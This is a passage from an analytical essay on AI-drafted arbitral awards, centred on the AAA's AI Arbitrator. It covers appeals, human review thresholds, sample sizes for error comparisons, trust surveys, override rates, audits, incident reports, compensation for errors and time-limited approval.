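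Losing parties can also test many passages of an award until a detector flags one. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of human paragraphs, and its mistakes are independent, a party that tests 20 human paragraphs has an 88% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.9²⁰). ChatGPT's output about the paragraph in LaPaglia's case was weaker evidence than a detector's flag, because it came with no error rate.

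Even a perfect AI detector would show only who wrote the text of an award. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* suggests that an arbitrator who reaches all the findings first and then uses AI to draft may be in a stronger position than one who asks AI for a ruling. Because the two awards could be identical, a court would need the prompts, drafts and timestamps to tell them apart. It is unsettled whether a losing party can obtain these records. The confidentiality of deliberations and the AAA's bar on calling the arbitrator as a witness are both obstacles. Losing parties also have only three months to challenge an award under the US Act and Quebec's code.

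An institution's records help when the arbitrator uses the official platform, but not when the arbitrator pastes the file into a private chatbot. Institutions could require every arbitrator to sign a statement with the award that lists any AI tools used and what each one did. This would give honest arbitrators a reason to keep track of their AI use. A dishonest arbitrator could still lie, but if evidence of the lie emerged, the false statement would support a claim of misconduct.

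A losing party may do better to challenge the award's contents than its authorship. If a decisive fact came from outside the record, the party had no chance to answer it, whether the arbitrator got it from a chatbot, a search engine or memory. ARIHQ and Osman may have had a similar argument, since neither side had argued the authorities on which Jeanniot relied, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*. But during the hearing, ARIHQ and Osman withdrew their claim about the right to be heard, so Sheehan did not rule on it.

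### Appeals, fresh hearings and missing records

The existing grounds for review do not allow a court to set aside an award merely because it is wrong. One response would be to allow fuller review of AI-drafted awards while the systems are new. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street* that parties cannot agree to broader court review under the Federal Arbitration Act. They can, however, add a review stage to the arbitration and agree that the award becomes final only after that stage.

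An appeal on the merits to human arbitrators could correct the 14-day error directly. Suppose 40 of 1,000 awards are wrong, and the losers appeal half of those and 5% of the 960 sound ones. That makes 68 appeals (20 + 48), which cost $204,000 at $3,000 each. If the appeal arbitrators correct 16 of the 20 wrong awards, each correction costs $12,750, about twice what the refit owner lost. A short appeal on one identified error might cost $600. Even if 68 of these corrected only 12 awards, each correction would cost $3,400.

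Such an appeal reduces finality relatively little, since more than 900 of the 1,000 awards would become final when the time to appeal ran out. Many businesses might still not want it. English law already allows appeals on points of law, and Mayer Brown notes that the parties to most international commercial arbitrations in London have excluded them. But they made that choice with human arbitrators in mind, and a business might want the right to appeal an award drafted by a system with no track record. A short appeal seems a sensible default for early AI-drafted awards, as long as both sides can opt out.

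A right to a fresh hearing on request goes much further, because the loser does not have to identify any error. An owner who must pay $34,000 would have good reason to request one, since it offers a second chance to win and delays payment. If most losers did the same, the AI-drafted award would become an expensive preliminary step.

The institution could require the owner to deposit the $34,000 first and to pay the contractor's extra costs if the new result was no better. These conditions would discourage requests made only for delay, but also requests from people who cannot afford the deposit. For two businesses, a fresh hearing on request gives up too much finality. It makes more sense for customers or workers who had to accept AI under a standard contract. The company would then be bound by the first award unless the customer or worker asked for a new hearing.

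The last proposal is to presume that nobody properly reviewed an award if the records of the review are missing. Current US law instead requires the party that wants an award vacated to prove its case. In April 2026, a federal appeals court upheld an award even though the arbitrators had failed to ensure that a proceeding was recorded, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn’t Invalidate Arbitrators’ Award* (2026).

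The case for the presumption is stronger when AI drafted the award. If nothing shows that the arbitrator opened the refit contract, that suggests nobody compared it with the draft, whereas a missing sound recording does not suggest that the arbitrators failed to listen. The presumption would still be unfair to a contractor who won fairly and had no control over the records. The platform could avoid most of that unfairness by refusing to issue an award until the record is complete. The arbitrator would then have to fill any gap, or read any unopened document, while the draft could still be changed. This would barely reduce finality, so it should apply to every AI-drafted award.

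If the institution later loses the records, Article 34(4) of the Model Law lets a court pause the challenge and send the award back so that the arbitrator can remove the defect, rather than annul the award immediately. In the refit dispute, the arbitrator could have read the contract and the emails and confirmed or changed the award within weeks. Instead, Osman has to start again before a new arbitrator, almost five years after it first asked for the money.

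## Changing the AI's role as evidence accumulates

Courts hear few challenges to arbitral awards and do not correct ordinary errors, so an arbitral institution will seldom learn from them that its AI adjudicator makes mistakes. It needs other evidence to decide whether to give the system a larger or smaller role. Much of the evidence it can easily collect is about trust, or what people believe about the system. Trustworthiness, or whether the system deserves that trust, is harder to measure. A shop owner may trust a polite, clear award that wrongly costs the owner $6,000. The institution needs trust to attract cases, since both sides have to opt in, but it should base the AI's role on trustworthiness.

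### What makes an AI judge seem fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the best-known early experiments on whether people see AI judges as fair. The experiments described legal proceedings to members of the public and varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret. People rated human judges as fairer, all else being equal. A hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap, and in some versions an AI proceeding seemed no less fair than a human one. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the judge to be than with human warmth.

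These experiments predate ChatGPT, so the size of the gap may have changed. A year later, Yalcin and colleagues reported in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* that people trusted algorithmic judges least in emotionally complex cases. This suggests that an invoice dispute is an easier place to start than a custody case. More recent work from University College Dublin found that explaining how the AI reached its decision raised people's trust in AI-assisted court rulings and made them less likely to want to appeal unfavourable ones, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

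Fewer appeals are welcome if the decisions are right, but if the AI invented a 14-day limit for reporting defects, an explanation that persuades the owner not to appeal does harm. Researchers could test for this by giving participants correct decisions and decisions with a planted error, with and without explanations. A good explanation would reduce appeals against the correct decisions and increase appeals against the flawed ones.

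### Why people who use AI tend to trust it

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey that the AAA ran with Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. A comparison of users with non-users cannot show that experience caused the trust, although the title implies that it did.

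Suppose 400 of 1,000 arbitrators trust AI before any of them has tried it. If 60% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600 start using it, there will be 360 users, of whom 240 (67%) trust AI, and 640 non-users, of whom 160 (25%) do. The survey results would show a large gap in trust between users and non-users even though nobody had changed their mind. The gap would widen if arbitrators who had a bad experience stopped using AI and answered as non-users.

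Early users may well be unusual, because they are a minority. In a survey reported in Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, 13% of arbitrators used AI tools. The quality of the tools could also explain both use and trust. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) describes company legal teams that came to trust their tools because the output was generally reliable, and then used them more.

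Other surveys suggest that using AI does not always build trust in it. Law360 Pulse's *Power Users Get Real About AI's Role At Work* reports that lawyers who use AI frequently are becoming less positive and more neutral about its adoption. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* surveyed 543 UK legal professionals, 94% of whom used AI, and found that regular use had done little to ease concerns about inaccurate output. The share worried about lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in 2026, according to Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers' AI worry list, research finds* (2026). News about invented citations may have caused some of that rise. LexisNexis sells AI tools built on legal sources, so it benefits from this worry, much as the AAA benefits from the opposite finding.

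The AAA has an interest in the survey's findings because it needs arbitration lawyers to recommend the AI Arbitrator. It also argues in *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* that people already trust human decision-makers whose reasoning they cannot see. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but it is a reason to want a better design. The AAA could give a randomly chosen half of 400 arbitrators access to a tool and later ask all 400 how much they trust it. Any difference beyond chance would come from having access. Even if access increased trust, that trust might be misplaced, because the arbitrators might simply have become used to fluent drafts.

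### Four roles and what each should require

An institution could expand the AI's role in four steps, taking each step separately for each kind of dispute. The numbers in the table are proposals, and the text below explains the less obvious ones.

| Role | Evidence needed first | Who decides | What sends it back a step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binding advice | Good results on closed cases, with few or no invented authorities | The institution | A recurring serious error, which should suspend the service |
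| Draft with full human review | Shadow testing on about 300 live cases, and reviewers who catch at least 60% of planted errors | The institution, after an auditor reports; both parties in each case | An invented authority in an issued award, or reviewers who catch fewer than 40% |
| Binding decision with human appeal | At most 9 serious errors in 1,000 test cases | A board that includes both sides' trade associations; lawmakers, where the law requires a human | 5 serious errors in 100 randomly checked awards |
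| Sampled review | Two years of the previous role without a step back | The same board and lawmakers | The same trigger, or a fault that recurs outside the sample |

An AI that only gives advice needs the least evidence of reliability, because either side can ignore it. But an owner who is wrongly advised that their complaint about a floor came too late may still drop a good claim, and nobody will record the error.

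Full review makes the reviewers part of the system, so an institution should test them along with the software. The evidence must also come from the kind of case the system will handle. A system's record in three hundred building disputes is weak evidence of how it will handle a dispute over a software licence.

The threshold for dropping full review is the error rate below which review adds more serious errors than it removes. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the serious errors and wrongly change 1% of the sound drafts. If *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error, review removes 0.6*e* errors per draft and adds 0.01(1 − *e*). These are equal when *e* is about 1.6%. If there are at most 9 serious errors in 1,000 cases, the institution can be 95% confident that the true rate is below this threshold.

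Under this test, an institution could drop human review sooner because it had done it badly. If careless reviewers catch only 20% of errors, for example, the break-even point rises to 4.8%. The board should therefore calculate the threshold from what good reviewers achieve with enough time and pay. If they catch 90% of errors and spoil only 0.2% of sound drafts, review would improve accuracy until the error rate fell to about 0.2%. Cost would probably decide the matter before then.

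Construction already has a precedent for binding decisions with a human appeal. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) suggests that AI-assisted decisions could become a digital version of dispute boards or statutory adjudication, which give builders rough interim rulings. In Britain, a statutory adjudicator normally decides within 28 days. The loser must pay any sum awarded, but can then have a court or arbitrator decide the dispute from the start. Under this rule, the refit owner would have to pay the $34,000 before a court or arbitrator reconsidered the floor, and the contractor might go out of business before repaying anything.

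Someone would still have to check a sample of these decisions to measure the error rate. If the institution issues 1,000 awards a quarter and checking 100 of them takes two hours each at $400 an hour, the checks cost $80,000, or $80 per award issued. If 1.6% of awards contain serious errors, the checks would reach the trigger of five or more serious errors in 100 by chance about once in 11 years. If the rate rose to 8%, they would reach it in the first quarter 91% of the time. At 5%, they would do so only 56% of the time, so the board should also look at results from several quarters together.

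Under sampled review alone, a person reads some of the awards before they are issued, and parties outside the sample have no right to a human decision. This is hard to justify in arbitration. If a fault affected 20 of 1,000 awards, a 10% sample would include two of them on average, and the other 18 losers would depend on someone recognising the pattern and reopening their cases. Dropping appeals to a person would also save little. If 68 of every 1,000 losers brought a $600 appeal, the appeals would cost about $41,000, half as much as the sampling. It would be better to keep both the sampling and the right to appeal.

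Evidence alone cannot authorise the later roles, because an institution's own rules or the courts at the seat may not let it act on even excellent results. The AAA's March 2025 guidance requires arbitrators to retain complete control over the decision and check AI output against primary sources, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). Bolado (2026) reported on 1 December, in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*, that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing an AI protocol that also keeps the decision with the arbitrator.

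Reducing the AI's role should require less evidence than expanding it. Restoring human review for three months costs money, but the institution usually cannot undo a wrong final award. Cases already under way should get the extra review too, since neither party loses anything it agreed to.

### How the AAA has expanded its tools

The AAA launched its AI Arbitrator, with full human review, in November 2025, before announcing a non-binding advisory tool, the Resolution Simulator, in March 2026. The order was more cautious for commercial disputes, because the Simulator covered them from its announcement, while the AI Arbitrator was still limited to construction disputes in May.

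In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, published in June, the AAA warned against confusing the two tools. The Simulator works from only one party's submissions, which limits what the AAA can learn from it. If it predicts that the contractor will win $40,000 and an arbitrator later awards $34,000, the model may have made a mistake, or the contractor may have left out the photographs of the floor. Many users will settle, leaving no award to compare with the prediction. The AAA could learn more if it asked both sides to run the Simulator on a shared file and, with their consent, compared its prediction with the eventual award.

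The American Arbitration Association (AAA) planned to expand its AI Arbitrator before the system had decided any cases. It announced in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a September 2025 release, that it would add more industries, dispute types and higher-value claims in 2026. The system had produced no award by March 2026, and *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that many lawyers liked the idea but did not want to go first. By December, the AI Arbitrator was open to commercial cases.

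Despite that timing, the AAA may have had evidence to support the expansion. According to its February slides, it defines, benchmarks and monitors accuracy, and it tested the system on completed cases before launch. It also learns from the arbitrators' edits and can slow or pause expansion. For commercial cases, it kept the opt-in rule and the human arbitrator, so it widened the range of disputes without giving the AI a larger role in each one, which is the more careful way to expand.

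The only criterion in the slides is "human parity" instead of "theoretical perfection". That is a sensible aim, but the slides include no error rate for humans or the system, no minimum number of cases and no result that would trigger a pause. A commercial party therefore cannot tell whether the system met a standard for commercial disputes or whether the AAA simply judged it ready.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) advertised savings show how easily evidence from one kind of case can be applied to another. At the top of its product page, the AAA now claims the same savings in cost and time for commercial cases as for construction cases. Further down, it attributes nearly the same figures to early results from construction disputes. The savings may hold for commercial cases too, but the AAA should report results for the two kinds of case separately.

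### How many cases a comparison takes

Suppose the AAA wants to know whether AI-drafted awards contain more serious errors than ordinary ones. The true rates are 8% and 5%, though nobody knows this yet. The AAA accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The number of awards that experts must check in each group is then

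*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)²

which is about 1,055. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Larger differences need far fewer cases, as the table shows. Its last two columns assume that the AI produces either 30 awards a year, if one in ten of 300 eligible cases opts in, or all 300.

| Error rates compared | Cases in each group | Years at 30 awards a year | Years at 300 awards a year |
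| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 5% and 20% | 73 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

At 30 cases a year, the AAA would find out within a few years if the system were disastrous, but it could not measure a moderate weakness until several generations of models had been replaced. Even 3.5 years is too long for a system whose model may change every few months. BriefGlance's *American Arbitration Association Rides AI Wave After Century of Dispute Resolution* puts the AAA's whole caseload at more than 500,000 cases in each of the past two years. One suitable case in 500 would fill a group within about a year, but only if the cases were similar enough to combine.

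A small study can make a weak system look equal to humans. With 100 cases in each group, the AAA would miss the difference between rates of 5% and 8% about 86% of the time. It could then truthfully report "no significant difference", which readers might mistake for parity with humans. To support a claim of parity, the AAA should state in advance how much worse the system may be, then show that any shortfall is smaller than that margin. If both true rates were 5% and the margin were three percentage points, this would take about 650 cases in each group.

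Shadow testing is cheaper because the system and the arbitrator decide the same cases. If both make a serious error in the same 3% of cases, about 600 shared files are enough to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one. The panel of experts can also skip the files on which the two agree, because these don't affect which is more accurate. If the two disagree in 15% of cases, the panel reads 90 files. At $2,400 per file for three experts, that costs $216,000, compared with about $5 million for reading 2,110 separate awards. The panel would still have to read a sample of the files on which the two agree to estimate the total error rate.

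The simple comparison is also weak because the two groups differ, and more opt-in cases would not fix that. *A Worthwhile Experiment*, a supportive article that the AAA published in May 2026, predicts that voluntary cases will be relatively small and straightforward. Suppose the system makes serious errors in 2% of simple disputes and 12% of difficult ones. If nine in ten opt-in cases are simple, its published error rate will be 3%. In a caseload split evenly between simple and difficult disputes, its error rate would be 7%. The AAA could get a fair comparison by finding parties who would accept either process, perhaps in return for a lower fee, and randomly assigning each case to one.

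### What published figures can hide

Parties cannot wait for a perfect experiment, and Travers Smith, a London law firm, suggests they would like to know whether human reviewers confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers changed the outcome, can mislead on its own. Suppose two institutions each report a rate of 3%. At the first, 5% of the AI's drafts were seriously wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, which left 2% of awards wrong. At the second, 15% were seriously wrong and reviewers caught 20% of those, which left 12% wrong.

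The override rate is especially hard to interpret for the AI Arbitrator because, as Mondaq observed in March, the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the submissions and the draft. An institution should publish its override rate alongside the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. At the first institution, dividing the 3% override rate by the 60% catch rate gives an estimate that 5% of drafts contained errors, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones and the overrides were all justified.

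Readers also need to know what a percentage counts. *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports that 67% of more than 250 legal professionals surveyed had overridden or corrected AI output at some point. That figure doesn't measure the share of outputs that were wrong, because a lawyer who corrected one memo in a thousand counts the same as one who corrects every memo.

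The number of corrections after an award is a poor measure of accuracy, because the AAA's rules confine corrections to slips such as wrong arithmetic. A rise might even be a good sign if the institution had just made corrections easier to request. Knowing what kinds of error were corrected and how the arbitrator missed them is more useful than the count.

Annulments are rarer still, since the grounds are narrow and a shop owner who lost $6,000 will seldom pay a lawyer to look for them. An institution learns almost nothing from 30 awards with no annulments. A rise in challenges is also hard to interpret. Experts told Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) that AI was leading to more challenges to awards, but this could reflect worse awards, more frequent use of AI or losing parties finding a new argument. An institution should at least separate the challenges that succeeded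 from those that failed, and give the reasons.

Complaints depend on whether parties know enough to complain. A contractor with ten cases may notice that the system keeps ignoring its annexes, while an owner with one case has no other cases to compare. The Dublin experiment adds another difficulty, because better explanations can reduce the wish to appeal without improving the decision. If an institution rewrites its explanations and complaints fall by half, it should ask a panel to read some awards before claiming that its decisions have become more accurate.

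Results by type of party can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the other figures, but they have to be compared with a baseline. A 70% win rate for contractors would be worrying if human arbitrators had found for them in only 50% of comparable cases. With 21 wins in 30 cases, the margin of error is wide, from about 54% to 86%, so small institutions should combine several years of results or rely on paired tests. They may also have to withhold figures that would let readers identify a party, for example if only one hotel chain used the service.

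Of these figures, the override rate and the planted-error result together provide the most information about awards that nobody challenges. The AAA already says it monitors performance continuously and evaluates the system for bias, so it presumably has some of the data. Publishing 30 results with wide margins of error would embarrass an institution mainly if it had implied that it knew more.

### Audits and incident reports

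An independent auditor would be most useful when the institution wants to change the AI's role. The auditor could check the figures, confirm that the test cases match the new kind of dispute, and report to the board before it votes. An institution's own committee is not a substitute. The American Arbitration Association titled its account of a survey it commissioned *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice*, and the title applies to arbitral institutions as well. A committee's existence is no evidence that it has ever stopped anything. An institution could supply some evidence by publishing a record of each time its committee delayed a release or refused an expansion.

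Incident reports cover serious faults that appear between audits. An institution could define an incident as any AI error that changed an outcome, or could have changed it if the reviewer had missed the error. If, before signing an award, an arbitrator finds a 14-day limit that the AI invented, the report would give the model version, the kind of error, how the arbitrator found it and how many other open cases might contain the same error. Near misses like this are worth reporting because they are more common than harmful awards and the institution can still correct the errors.

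In its July release notes, the AAA told users that the software could wrongly report that the claimant had filed no position statement. An incident report would go further by including how many cases this affected, whether an arbitrator relied on the false notice and whether the AAA told the parties.

Incident counts have the same weakness as complaints, since they include only what somebody noticed and reported. A careful institution may report 40 incidents while a careless one reports two. Penalising institutions for high counts would therefore discourage reporting. It would be better to penalise them for unreported incidents, which an auditor can find by comparing arbitrators' edits with the incident log.

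### Paying for errors

Liability would give institutions a financial reason to find faults, but US law generally protects arbitrators and the institutions that administer their cases from lawsuits over awards. Removing that protection entirely would encourage losing parties to sue. An institution could instead promise compensation for a short list of provable errors, such as an invented legal authority that supported the result, a contract clause that nobody read or a document that the system never processed. The owner who lost $6,000 because of a nonexistent time limit would receive that amount from the institution, and the contractor's award would remain final.

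If 2% of awards contain such an error and the average loss is $6,000, the promise costs $120 per case, which seems affordable next to a $2,500 fee. An institution with 300 cases a year could insure the risk for about $36,000 plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

A fault shared across many disputes would cost far more. If an update made the system misread handover emails in 100 disputes, the claims would come to $600,000, nearly 17 years of those premiums. An insurer would probably cap its payments, exclude untested changes, or ask for an audit first. These conditions would be useful in themselves, but the premium would be less informative at the start. An insurer with 30 past cases knows no more about the error rate than anyone else, so a high premium could reflect its lack of data more than the system's actual risk.

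Compensation also doesn't help when the dispute is about judgment. If the arbitrator reasonably decides that a slightly uneven floor is good enough, the owner has no claim, even if another arbitrator would have disagreed. And if compensation depends on a claim, it works only when the owner learns of the error, so the institution should have to pay when its auditor finds one, without waiting for a claim.

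### Approval that expires

Once an institution has expanded the AI's role, someone normally has to prove a problem to reverse the expansion. If the expansion expires automatically, the institution has to justify renewing it. For example, the board could let a named model version make binding decisions, subject to human appeal, in documents-only construction cases under $50,000 for 12 months. If the institution had not produced new results by the end of that period, full human review would return.

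A new model would end the approval early unless the institution had rerun the stored test files and the results still met the standard. Developers sometimes withdraw old models, so an institution should start testing a replacement months before a withdrawal. Otherwise the board would have to choose between approving an untested version and restoring full review in hundreds of cases within a week. Keeping some trained arbitrators under contract would make restoring full review realistic.

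Expiry could easily become routine renewal. To make that harder, the board should publish the error rate, the number of cases and any dissenting votes with each renewal decision, and it should not be able to lower the standard at the same meeting where it applies it. The written conditions would then survive a change of management, such as the recent one at the AAA. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reported the chief executive's departure on 2 October 2026 and the appointment of an interim leader.

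Retesting on a fixed date costs money even when the system works well. Rerunning 300 files and paying a panel to read the changed results might cost $50,000 a year, which is $5 per case for an institution with 10,000 cases and about $1,667 for one with 30. Small institutions could share a test set and a panel, or keep full human review, which would take two hours and cost $800 per case, less than they would spend on their own retesting.
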